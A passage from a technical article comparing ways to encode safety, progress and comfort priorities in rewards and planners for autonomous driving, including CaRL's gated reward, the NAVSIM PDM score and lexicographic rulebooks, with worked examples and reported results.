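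The designer still chooses the thresholds and bounds and decides which class each requirement belongs to. In the draft's race car example, steering counts as gentle up to a tenth of the maximum angle, and the car met this preference only 27% of the time. A looser threshold would have raised that figure without any change in the driving.

HPRS also needs measurements that change gradually, such as distance or speed, and according to its paper, these may not be available in systems whose state jumps. If the only available measurement is whether a door is open, the goal's score stays at 0 until the door opens, so the potential doesn't guide the agent toward opening it.

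The largest tasks had seven requirements, and the team calls handling many conflicting requirements an open challenge. Each extra preference can add as much as 1 point to the potential, while the goal's own term never exceeds 1. With 20 preferences instead of five, a car that has driven 60% of the lap and meets all of them would have a potential of 1 + 0.6 + 12 = 13.6. A car that has finished the lap but meets only half of them would have a lower potential, 12.

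## What happens when progress is multiplied by safety?

HPRS multiplies the scores of ranked requirements inside a potential, but a designer can also multiply the reward itself. A *gate* is a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rest of a score. A gate of 1 leaves the rest of the score unchanged, a gate of 0 makes it 0, and a value in between shrinks it proportionally.

### Route progress as the only source of points

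Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built a driving reward from gates:

reward = R · p₁ · p₂ · … − T

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. T is a small penalty on the last step of some episodes. Each p is a gate for a requirement that the car may break to avoid something worse:

| Requirement | Gate |
|---|---|
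| Stay off the pavement and out of oncoming lanes | 0 during a violation |
| Keep to the lane centre (except at junctions) | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Obey the speed limit | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Keep clear of other road users | 0.5 if a forecast shows a collision within one second |
| Drive comfortably | Loses a twelfth for each of six limits exceeded |

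Serious violations end the episode. These are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for the other violations.

For example, a car that drives 4 km/h too fast and exceeds two comfort limits keeps 0.5 × 0.83, or about 42%, of the reward for each metre. It can't earn back the rest later, because the route offers only 100 points in total.

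A gate has no effect on a stationary car, because there is no progress to multiply. The comfort and forecast gates therefore keep applying for 500 steps after a violation, or 50 seconds in CARLA training. Gates that an untrained policy can't avoid triggering must stay above 0, or the car would never receive any reward to learn from.

This reward solves the blocked-road problem. The agent loses no points by waiting behind the obstacle and loses 1 point by driving into it, so the best policy is to wait, whatever the discount factor.

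### Waiting for the next red light

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier policy for the CARLA driving simulator. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate at every step.

At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward at every step with no risk of collision. Lights in CARLA are red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached a green light. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before the light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it.

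The sum also failed when the team increased the *mini-batch size*, the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over in each update. Larger mini-batches make it practical to collect data from many simulators at once. The table shows the driving score, averaged over five training runs. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
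|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's product | 21 | 38 |

With the summed reward and large mini-batches, the car didn't drive at all on many routes, because standing still earned good rewards for position and heading. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but not to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps smooths learning, which makes a policy more likely to get stuck in this kind of behavior.

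The comparison changes two things at once, since CaRL's reward multiplies its terms instead of adding them as Roach's does, and it also drops Roach's hand-written hints. With the better mini-batch size for each reward, CaRL scores 38 and Roach 34, a small difference given how much the runs varied. The driving score also multiplies progress by penalties for infractions, so CaRL's reward is close to the metric used to evaluate it. The clearer advantage of CaRL's reward is that larger mini-batches improved the policy instead of ruining it, as they did with Roach's.

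That made much longer training possible. With mini-batches of 16,384 and 300 million steps, which took a week on one server with eight GPUs, the driving score reached 64. The same design scored 31 after 10 million steps with mini-batches of 1,024. Roach, trained with its original settings, scored 22.

PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, still scored 73. It completed every route, while CaRL covered 82% of the distance, and it hit fewer vehicles. But it also received information that no real car would have: which type of hazard was coming and how the simulator had set it up. CaRL drove 31% faster. Its most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that had run a red light.

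The team also trained CaRL for nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real traffic. nuPlan's score, from 0 to 100, combines a weighted average of progress, safety margin, speed and comfort with gates for violations such as collisions.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned by imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |

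CaRL beat the best earlier learned planner, by a wide margin in traffic that reacts to the car, but not the rules.

### What a crash costs under CaRL's reward

R is a percentage, so the terminal penalty of 1 equals one per cent of the route. The training routes are 1 km long, so a collision loses the car the reward for 10 m of progress, plus any reward it would have received afterwards.

The reward therefore fails Knox and colleagues' comparison with a parked car. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so a guaranteed crash scores higher than not driving. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that the car wouldn't learn to avoid driving early in training.

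A car can usually wait and go later rather than park permanently. Without discounting, a short wait doesn't reduce the return, so any avoidable crash risk lowers it. But the team trained with γ = 0.99, and at that discount waiting reduces the return substantially.

Suppose a car on a 1 km route drives at CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 km/h and is far from the finish. It earns about 0.046 points per step, and its discounted future reward is about 4.6. If it first waits five seconds for a gap in the traffic, its discounted future reward falls to 2.8. If it sets off at once and crashes, it gets −1. Setting off at once therefore has the higher expected return as long as the crash risk is below about 32%. With a terminal penalty of 100 instead of 1, that threshold would be about 1.7%.

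In nuPlan, every scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, after which a crash would no longer reduce its reward. Policies trained there drove aggressively and were less careful to avoid collisions. The team therefore multiplied the usual reward by 0.4 and added 0.4 points for every step without a serious violation. A parked car now earns 60 points and a car that crashes halfway earns 49.6, so driving into a certain crash is no longer better than parking. Driving still has the higher expected return at any crash risk below 79%.

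### The PDM score

Many driving models from 2025 and 2026 train on another product, the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score of the NAVSIM benchmark. The model sees a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then scores the plan without letting the other vehicles react to it. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NORD*, give the formula:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12

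Every term lies between 0 and 1. The first two are gates, and the collision gate counts only collisions that are the car's fault. Chen and colleagues used the same formula to train policies with DriveReward. The table shows how the formula ranks simple plans on a clear road.

| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | (5 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 1 |
| 90% of the possible progress | (4.5 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.96 |
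| Parked | (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.58 |
| Full progress, too close to another car | (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 | 0.58 |
| At-fault collision, or off the road | 0 × … | 0 |

The gates rank single outcomes sensibly, with the crash below the parked car. They don't protect the safety margin, which is part of the sum, so a car that makes full progress while getting dangerously close to another car scores the same as a parked car.

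Gates also don't give safety strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. A plan that is perfect except for a crash risk q has an expected score of 1 − q, which is higher than the score for parking if q is below about 42% per scene. Raising progress from 90% to 100% makes up for a crash risk of about 4%. At 10 m/s, a four-second scene covers 40 m, so a car that took this risk in every scene would crash about once per kilometre.

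A designer can lower the accepted risk by scoring a crash below zero. A crash would have to score about −41 for parking to beat driving at any crash risk above 1%. The gate is then a large penalty and creates the same difficulty for an untrained policy as before.

Some training rewards make even more risk worthwhile than the published score does. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs ten families of driving models under the same conditions. For training models of the ReCogDrive family, it gave progress a weight of 10 instead of 5. If the rest of the formula stays the same, driving then earns a higher expected reward than staying parked up to a crash risk of 59%, and the last tenth of progress is worth a crash risk of about 6%. The heavier weight doesn't seem to have helped, since the average score over clean and degraded camera images rose slightly, from 91.8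 to 92.1, when the weight was put back to 5.

### Good plans next to bad ones

A gate that jumps from 1 to 0 can give almost identical plans very different scores. Fu and colleagues sampled six plans from their best model in each of 12,146 test scenes. In 153 scenes, the best and worst scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100. In 143 of these, the best and worst plans were never more than a metre apart. In one scene, where those plans were at most 46 cm apart, two of the six plans scored about 87 and the other four scored 0 for leaving the road.

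This affects published results, because some papers report the best of several plans, chosen using the true scores. For most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested, choosing the best of six plans this way added 0.9 to 1.3 points, more than the 0.83-point gap between the best and fifth-best earlier methods. In one version of their own model, the 143 scenes with nearly identical plans accounted for 42% of the gain.

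The highest-scoring plans also tend to lie close to the edge, where a little more progress would cause a violation. In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate plans for a requested score. At first, requesting higher scores made the plans worse, because they made more progress but were less safe. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by training the model on when a plan leaves the road or comes close to a collision, instead of only whether it does. The time-to-collision score rose from 88.8 to 94.9 out of 100. They also added random noise to the progress and overall scores, so that the model learned to aim for a range of good scores.

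Below its threshold, a safety gate gives a light bump and a high-speed collision the same score of 0. If a crash is unavoidable, the gated score therefore doesn't reward braking to reduce the impact, whereas Abouelazm and colleagues' weighted sum does.

### The same reward with two learning algorithms

The models in these experiments are mostly *vision-language-action models*, which are large language models with image input, adapted to output driving plans. They first learn to imitate recorded drives and then train on the PDM score with reinforcement learning.

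A common algorithm for the second stage is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). It samples several plans for the same scene, usually eight, subtracts the group's average score from each plan's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Rawal and colleagues trained their model, NoRD, with each algorithm on the same reward.

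| Score out of 100 | Imitation only | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM score | 76.7 | 77.2 | 85.6 |
| No collision | 96.5 | 91.9 | 97.6 |
| On the road | 86.4 | 90.1 | 94.9 |
| Progress | 71.6 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| Time to collision | 90.4 | 80.1 | 93.5 |
| Comfort | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With GRPO, the car collided more often and kept less distance, but it also made more progress and left the road less often. The formula allows such gains to offset the losses, and the overall score rose slightly. With Dr. GRPO, both safety and progress improved, so the reward alone doesn't determine which trade-off the model learns.

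Rawal and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's division by the spread of scores within each group of plans. NoRD had learned from relatively little data, and in difficult scenes, such as sharp turns, some of its plans succeeded and others failed. The scores in these groups vary widely, so GRPO divides by a large number and NoRD learns little from them.

For example, half the plans in one scene might crash and be scored 0 by the gate, while the others score 0.9. In another scene, half might score 0.95 and half 1. After the division, the plans in both scenes are rated +1 or −1, so avoiding a crash counts no more than a slight gain in progress. Without the division, the ratings are ±0.45 in the first scene and ±0.025 in the second, so avoiding a crash counts 18 times as much as the slight gain.

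Training on the PDM score didn't reduce collisions in the ReCogDrive family either. Fu and colleagues broke down the gain from reinforcement learning for three pairs of models. The score rose by 4.1 to 4.8 points, with 2.2 to 2.7 points coming from staying on the road and about 1.7 from progress. Collisions barely changed the score.

Fu and colleagues also started from a model that had already learned to handle blurred and darkened images. Reinforcement learning on clear images made it more sensitive to both blur and darkening. Under blur, its safety margin and collision scores fell more than before, though better progress partly offset this. They conclude that the policy keeps prioritizing progress when image quality is poor, which reduces its safety margin.

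### What the reward left out

The extended PDM score in the second version of NAVSIM adds driving in the right direction, obeying traffic lights, lane keeping and *extended comfort*, which measures whether consecutive plans agree. A car replaces its plan repeatedly while driving, so even smooth plans can produce a jerky ride if each differs from the last.

Fu and colleagues scored models on this version before and after reinforcement learning on a reward without the extra terms.

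| Model | PDM score | Extended comfort | Extended PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.4 → 90.7 | 86.2 → 27.5 | 86.4 → 81.3 |
| Qwen-Drive | 88.0 → 90.5 | 63.7 → 19.7 | 85.8 → 82.0 |
| NoRD | 76.6 → 85.8 | 81.9 → 80.0 | 76.3 → 84.5 |

A larger ReCogDrive model's extended comfort score fell from 85.4 to 21.5. In both ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive, training raised the score it optimised and lowered the broader one. The ordinary comfort term couldn't prevent this, because the reward scores each plan separately. That term was also already at or near 100 for almost every model.

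A model can drive well and still plan consistently. DriveWAM, which has no language component, had a PDM score of 90.1 and an extended comfort score of 88.3. Random sampling isn't the main cause of inconsistent plans. When Fu and colleagues used the same starting noise for every plan, or averaged four plans, extended comfort in one of their models rose by at most half a point.

NoRD almost avoided the problem, and Fu and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that it builds its plans by joining half-second pieces from a fixed set of 2,048, made by grouping similar pieces of recorded drives. This limits how much its plans can change during training. AutoVLA, which also builds plans from a fixed set, scored 83.2 for extended comfort after reinforcement learning. But NoRD may simply have had less time to drift, because its reinforcement learning lasted only 160 steps, compared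 with 14,530 in Fu and colleagues' own runs.

### Few terms or many?

CaRL is often a good argument for a simple reward. Its reward is simple in that a car can earn points only by making progress, but it also has five gates and six ways to end an episode. By contrast, a parked car can earn points for its position and heading in Roach's sum, and it gets more than half of the maximum PDM score.

Jaeger and colleagues also tested a reward closer to a sum. For nuPlan, they added safety margin, speed and comfort to progress, in the same proportions as the benchmark's score. With twice as much training data, the results rose to 93.9 in replayed traffic and 93.1 in reactive traffic, both above the rule-based planner. The comfort score in replayed traffic rose from 89.1 to 97.1, while the collision score stayed about the same. They trained this policy with mini-batches of 8,192, so at least some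 summed rewards work with large mini-batches.

In early tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made the policy worse because the policy got stuck not driving. An untrained policy can't get stuck this way in nuPlan, because the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the sum only for maximizing the nuPlan score.

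The extended comfort results are the strongest argument for including everything that matters in the reward, since training can worsen whatever the reward doesn't measure. But including a requirement doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet it. In the DriveReward experiments, comfort was part of the reward and still fell by more than half on a separate test. Fu and colleagues suggest adding extended comfort to the reward, though they haven't tried it. Training would then have to compare plans from consecutive moments instead of scoring each plan alone.

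When a parked car could satisfy a requirement, multiplying progress by a score for that requirement seems safer than adding points for it, because a parked car makes no progress and so earns nothing. But these multipliers, or gates, become harder to balance as more are added. A car that scores 0.9 on each of 15 gates keeps only about 21% of its reward, and most of any further improvement could come from whichever gates are easiest to satisfy.

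Gates also don't rank the requirements. Under CaRL's reward, driving 4 km/h too fast and being within a second of a collision each halve the reward earned per metre.

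## How can strict priority be enforced without choosing weights?

Weighted sums, HPRS and gates all reduce the requirements to one number, so a large enough gain in progress or comfort can outweigh some added risk of a crash. The alternative is to keep a separate score for each requirement and compare the scores in order of importance. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic* order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing the second letters only if the first letters are the same.

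### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues define a *rule* as a function that takes a complete outcome, including what everyone else on the road did, and returns a violation score. The score is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities among them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less.

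The scores must still distinguish better options from worse ones when the car can't comply. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that is bound to hit someone still brakes. Their framework doesn't treat any task as impossible, so if every option is terrible, the car must pick the least terrible one.

The priorities can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Suppose a truck has stopped in the car's lane. In the table, which adapts an example from Censi and colleagues, 1 means a violation and 0 means compliance.

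| Trajectory | Blocked by the truck | Too close to the truck | Crosses the lane line | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer |
| Pass with room to spare | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

The rule against being blocked comes first, followed by clearance and lane keeping, which the designer hasn't ranked against each other, and then path length. Both ways of passing the truck beat staying behind it because they do better on the top rule. But the rulebook doesn't determine which way of passing is better, because they are equal on the top rule, squeezing past is worse on clearance, and passing with room to spare is worse on lane keeping.

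An unranked pair is different from a tie. If squeezing past and passing widely were tied, a slightly shorter path for either would make it the better choice. If they are unranked, the same change leaves them unranked.

Designers can leave such gaps on purpose. For example, a regulator could publish a base rulebook for each company to complete. Censi and colleagues prove that ranking two unranked rules, merging two rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already expresses. Adding a new rule at the top could reverse preferences set by the rules below it.

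The order of the rules can also reflect who is to blame. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of a car driving at 9.5 m/s, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The planner could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding other collisions, it stayed in its lane.

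### Learning the objectives in order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to learning. Their algorithms look for policies that maximise the first reward, then for those among them that maximise the second, and so on. They proved that the algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies.

A method of this kind that uses Q-values stores a separate one for each objective. In each state, it chooses an action as follows:

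1. Start with all available actions.
2. Keep those whose Q-value for the first objective is within a *tolerance* of the best.
3. Among these, keep those whose Q-value for the second objective is within a tolerance of the best that remains.
4. Repeat for the other objectives, then pick any action that is left.

For example, a car behind a slow tractor has three options.

| Action | Probability of no crash | Probability of arriving on time |
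|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 99.90% | 20% |
| Overtake slowly | 99.85% | 90% |
| Overtake fast | 99.00% | 95% |

With a tolerance of zero, the car stays behind the tractor. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points for safety and zero for arrival, it overtakes slowly, and with one percentage point for safety it overtakes fast. The designer now chooses tolerances instead of weights, and they influence how the car drives just as much.

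A tolerance of zero is rarely practical because learned Q-values contain errors. If the estimates for two equally safe actions differed by 0.01 percentage points by chance, the agent would choose between them based on that error and ignore arrival time.

The tolerance applies at every step, so the losses can add up. The safety Q-value of an action assumes that the car will drive as safely as possible afterwards, but at the next step the car may give up another 0.1 percentage points. Over 100 steps, the probability of avoiding a crash could fall by up to 10 percentage points. To limit that total loss to 0.1 points, the designer has to set the tolerance to 0.001 points per step, which may be smaller than the errors in the Q-values.

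#### Thresholds and later methods

Older methods use a fixed threshold instead of a tolerance, and ignore any safety beyond it. With a threshold of 99.8%, the car treats staying behind and overtaking slowly as equally safe, and chooses between them based on arrival. On a more dangerous road where no action reaches 99.8%, the car picks the safest one. In 2018, Changjian Li and Krzysztof Czarnecki used a neural-network version of this method to train a simulated car to yield and change lanes in city traffic. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this line of work.

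Q-value methods compare a list of actions, which is awkward when an action, such as a steering angle, can take any value. At each update to the policy network, *LPPG-RL* (2025) instead searches for a change that improves a lower-priority objective without working against the higher-priority ones.

Suppose a policy has two parameters. Safety improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and progress improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1), so a step in the second direction would reduce safety. Removing the part that opposes safety leaves (0, 1). A small step in this direction still improves progress and leaves safety almost unchanged. The method works with standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimization. The program estimates these directions from a limited number of episodes, so an individual update can still make the policy less safe.

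*LexiSafe* (2026) applies a lexicographic order of safety and reward to offline learning, in which the policy learns from recorded data rather than trial and error.

The objectives can also be temporal logic formulas. In 2021, Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues trained policies on ordered lists of them, using an automaton to track progress on each formula. The policy maximises the probability of satisfying the first formula, then, among the policies that are best for the first, the probability of satisfying the second, and so on. This suits a list like "never hit a wall, then always eventually return to the charger", because each formula has its own success probability.

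Training on a rulebook's rules doesn't automatically include their order of priority. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the program that detects objects in a car's camera images, using violation scores from four rules covering collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress. They deliberately left out that order, so the scores worked as an ordinary reward.

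### What a single reward can't express

Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that, except in trivial cases, no single reward that depends only on the current situation can rank all policies the way a lexicographic order does. This is because a lexicographic order over policies violates the continuity axiom. If avoiding crashes comes first, the order ranks a policy that never crashes but often fails to arrive above one that arrives more often but has a tiny crash risk. Under a single reward, the second policy scores higher once its crash risk is low enough. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore use an ordered list of numbers instead.

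The result concerns only the ranking of all policies, while training just needs the best one. In a task with a finite number of states and actions, the program only has to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. Suppose the crash probabilities of any two such policies are either equal or at least 0.1 percentage points apart, and the lower-ranked rewards can vary by at most 10 points in total. Then a crash penalty above 10,000 guarantees that the best policy under the single reward is also best under the strict order.

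But the designer would have to know that smallest difference before training, which depends on the probabilities the algorithm is supposed to learn. If the car can steer at any angle, there may be no smallest difference.

In practice, few designers want strict priority in the literal sense. A designer who can state an acceptable crash risk can use a small tolerance, or a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on expected cost. Both methods require choosing a number for safety, but not a weight for comfort.

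### Would strict priority ever let a car drive?

Taken literally, strict priority for safety could make a car useless:

1. Under a strict order, a lower-ranked rule matters only between options that are exactly tied on every higher rule.
2. In real traffic, almost every action slightly changes the probability of a crash.
3. So exact ties on safety almost never occur, and the lower-ranked rules never decide anything.
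4. The option with the lowest crash risk is often to stay parked, so the car should not drive.

The first step is true by definition. The second is true of the crash probability, but not of every safety score. A planner that predicts a single future may find thousands of trajectories with no collision and give them all a score of exactly zero. The lower rules can then choose among these tied trajectories, but only because the planner ignores uncertainty about the future.

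The third step follows if the safety score is the crash probability itself. The same difficulty arises with any score that varies continuously. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rules. One trajectory has violation scores of 3.005 and 100, and the other has 3.006 and 2. A strict order ranks the first trajectory higher because its score on the first rule is 0.001 lower, although it is far worse on the second rule.

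The last step doesn't always hold, because standing still isn't always safest. A car that stops in a motorway lane is likely to be hit. But even when moving is safer, the car would go wherever the risk was lowest, regardless of where its passengers wanted to go.

The objection therefore holds when a designer gives strict priority to the exact crash probability. The designer can avoid the problem only by defining safety so that many options count as equally safe.

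#### Why a fixed limit works better than a tolerance

A tolerance creates such ties, but it can also make comparisons inconsistent. Suppose a car can take three routes, and two routes tie on safety if they differ by at most 0.15 percentage points.

| Route | Probability of no crash | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 99.8% | 3 |
| Medium | 99.9% | 2 |
| Careful | 100% | 1 |

Bold beats Medium because they tie on safety and Bold makes more progress. Medium beats Careful for the same reason. But Careful beats Bold because it is 0.2 points safer, so the preferences form a cycle.

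The learning method above avoids the circle by comparing each option with the safest one available, but this means that closing a route the car wasn't going to use can make it drive less safely. With all three routes open, the method keeps Medium and Careful and picks Medium. If roadworks close the Careful route, Medium becomes the safest, Bold is within the tolerance, and the car takes Bold.

A fixed limit doesn't have this problem. If any route with at least a 99.85% chance of no crash counts as safe enough, the car prefers Medium to Bold whether or not the Careful route is open.

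### Risk-aware rulebooks

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, added such limits to rulebooks. The original rulebook compares outcomes, but a car has to choose its trajectory before it knows what other people will do. Each rule therefore gets a *risk measure* ρ, which turns the range of possible violations into one number, and a limit γ:

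score of a trajectory = max(ρ − γ, 0)

All trajectories within the limit score zero, so they tie and are compared using the lower-ranked rules. The risk measure can be the average violation, the worst possible violation, or a level that the violation exceeds only with a given probability. Each rule can use a different measure. Wongpiromsarn proved that the resulting comparisons never form a cycle.

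In an example from the paper, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. One of them might step into the road. Some pedestrians are more likely to cross if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way.

| Option | Probability of hitting someone | Impact speed | Distance moved from lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0 m |
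| Slow down gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 0 m |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 m |
| Keep going but move over | 0 | – | 1 m |

Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come last and are not ranked against each other. Gentle braking makes a collision ten times as likely, though slightly less severe.

If the rulebook allows no collision risk and no deviation from the lane position, the car brakes hard to a stop, as the objection predicts, even though 98% of the time no pedestrian would have entered the road whatever the car did. If the rulebook accepts a 0.1% probability of a collision, the car keeps going. If it allows less collision risk than that but accepts a deviation of 1 m, the car moves over. The car can also brake gently, for example if the rule limits the worst possible impact speed to 14 m/s and moving over counts as a violation.

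So the same priorities can lead to any of the four choices, depending on the risk measures and limits. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for everyone, and presents the method as a way to explain the choice to regulators. The method makes the accepted risk explicit. Even at a limit of 0.1%, a car that passed ten such groups a day would hit someone about once every 100 days.

Limits also leave two problems. The first is that the rulebook gives no credit for reducing risk further once it is below the limit. If the rulebook accepts both a 0.1% collision risk and a 1 m deviation, staying on course and moving over are tied, although moving over removes the risk. A designer could fix this by adding a second collision rule, without a limit, at the bottom of the rulebook. The second problem is that when every option exceeds the limit, the car still chooses the one with the lowest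 risk, however small its advantage.

### Planning in strict order

Recent work on strict priorities in driving includes planners that use a known vehicle model or a simulator to calculate a trajectory for the current situation, without training a policy.

The standard way to plan in strict order is to optimise the most important rule, fix the result as a constraint, optimise the next rule, and continue down the list. With twelve rules, the planner has to solve twelve problems in a row.

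Halder and colleagues solve only one. They divide each rule's violation score into a few intervals, number the intervals from zero upwards, and write the numbers side by side in binary. Suppose collisions have two levels (0 and 1), lack of progress has seven (0 to 6) and leaving the lane has four (0 to 3). The rules then need one, three and two binary digits:

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Total |
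|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the obstacle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The trajectory with the lowest total is the best under strict priority. The total is still a weighted sum, with weights of 32, 4 and 1, but the number of levels determines them, so nobody has to tune them. These weights enforce strict priority because each one exceeds the largest total that the lower-priority rules can reach.

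The designer chooses intervals instead of weights, and the boundaries between intervals can change how trajectories rank. If two trajectories fall in the same interval for progress, the lane rule determines which ranks higher, even if the other makes somewhat more progress. In a test with eight conflicting rules, finer intervals brought the solutions closer to those of the exact order.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with twelve rules, including rules on safe distances, speed limits and making way for ambulances. The planner took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule method. The rule-by-rule method also found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, partly because the solver samples trajectories and few samples meet the fixed constraints exactly. When it found one, the two methods produced plans of nearly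 the same quality.

The new planner isn't yet fast enough for the simulated car, which needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds. It also assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity.

The same total could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, but two problems would return. Averaging over chance outcomes would let gains on lower-priority rules make up for a small crash risk. With the experiment's twelve rules, the total has 52 binary digits, so a neural network would also have to predict values up to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ accurately enough to distinguish totals that differ by 1.

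#### Planning with risk limits

Wongpiromsarn's later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), presents a search method for risk-aware rulebooks. The method divides the possible trajectories into regions, calculates how risky the trajectories in each region could be, and discards the regions that can't contain the best one. It works through the rules in order, with a cap on the computation for each. After finding a trajectory that meets a rule's limit, it continues searching at that rule to discard regions in which every trajectory breaks the limit.

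In a simulated motorway merge, the car had to join a gap between two vehicles. The rules, in order of priority, covered collisions, how hard the car behind had to brake, the gaps to both vehicles, and comfort. The initial trajectory was uncomfortable and made the car behind brake too hard. The method found a trajectory that met the limits for the first three rules and reduced the comfort violation from 0.6 to 0.4.

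The search took about 50 milliseconds and used about 370 risk values. That time excludes calculating the values, most of which required 200 simulated merges each. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network would usually replace these simulations. The method's guarantees don't yet cover the errors such a network would make.

The collision limit also allows some collisions. It requires the average overlap between the vehicles in the worst 5% of simulations (10 out of 200) to be at most 1.5 cm. One merge in 200 could therefore end in a collision with a 15 cm overlap without breaking the limit.

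#### Giving up strictness for speed

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) returned to weights in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* so that their planner could run in real time. They group the rules into four levels (safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency), with much larger penalties for the higher levels. They say that this only biases the planner towards the priorities, since a large enough gain at a lower level can still outweigh a safety violation. The penalties are also squared, so very small violations are barely penalised.

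In return, the planner typically needed 28 milliseconds per plan, and never more than 104. In 150 scenarios based on recorded traffic, it complied with the safety and traffic rules about as well, on average, as the human drivers in the recordings. But it did worse on some rules. For example, its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower for the speed limit and 2.9 points lower for the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces.

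### Testing an order against human judgement

A strict order needs no weights, but someone still has to choose the order. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote formulas or scores for 19 driving rules and noted that there are more than 10³⁵ ways to rank them if some may remain unranked. They therefore sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups.

To test the ranking, they used a dataset of 92 traffic scenarios in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. Collision avoidance and the other safety-critical rules ranked first, followed by staying on the correct part of the road, safety-enhancing rules such as keeping clear of other vehicles, driving predictably, and precautionary rules. The data didn't allow them to include progress and comfort.

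| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Ranked groups | 80.9% |
| Ranked groups with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Older rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Random forest (learned from the data) | 82.3% |
| Separate ranking for each scenario | 86.0% |

The ranked groups did almost as well as a model trained on people's choices, even though the team set the ranking without using the data. No method is likely to reach 100%, because people disagree with each other. A typical participant agreed with the majority about 84% of the time.

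For the last row, a program adjusted the ranking separately for each scenario. It always kept the safety-critical rules at the top, and repeatedly swapped the two groups whose exchange most improved the agreement with people until no swap helped. It needed only two rounds and did as well as trying every possible order. But with 24 possible orders for each scenario, some of the improvement may come from fitting quirks in people's answers.

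The adjusted rankings can also show what a rule is missing. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. Swerving to give them more room ranked higher by default, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people considered that the pedestrians had caused the problem. A ranking that distinguishes between violations by the car and violations by others might handle this better, as it did for collisions in Censi and colleagues' experiment.

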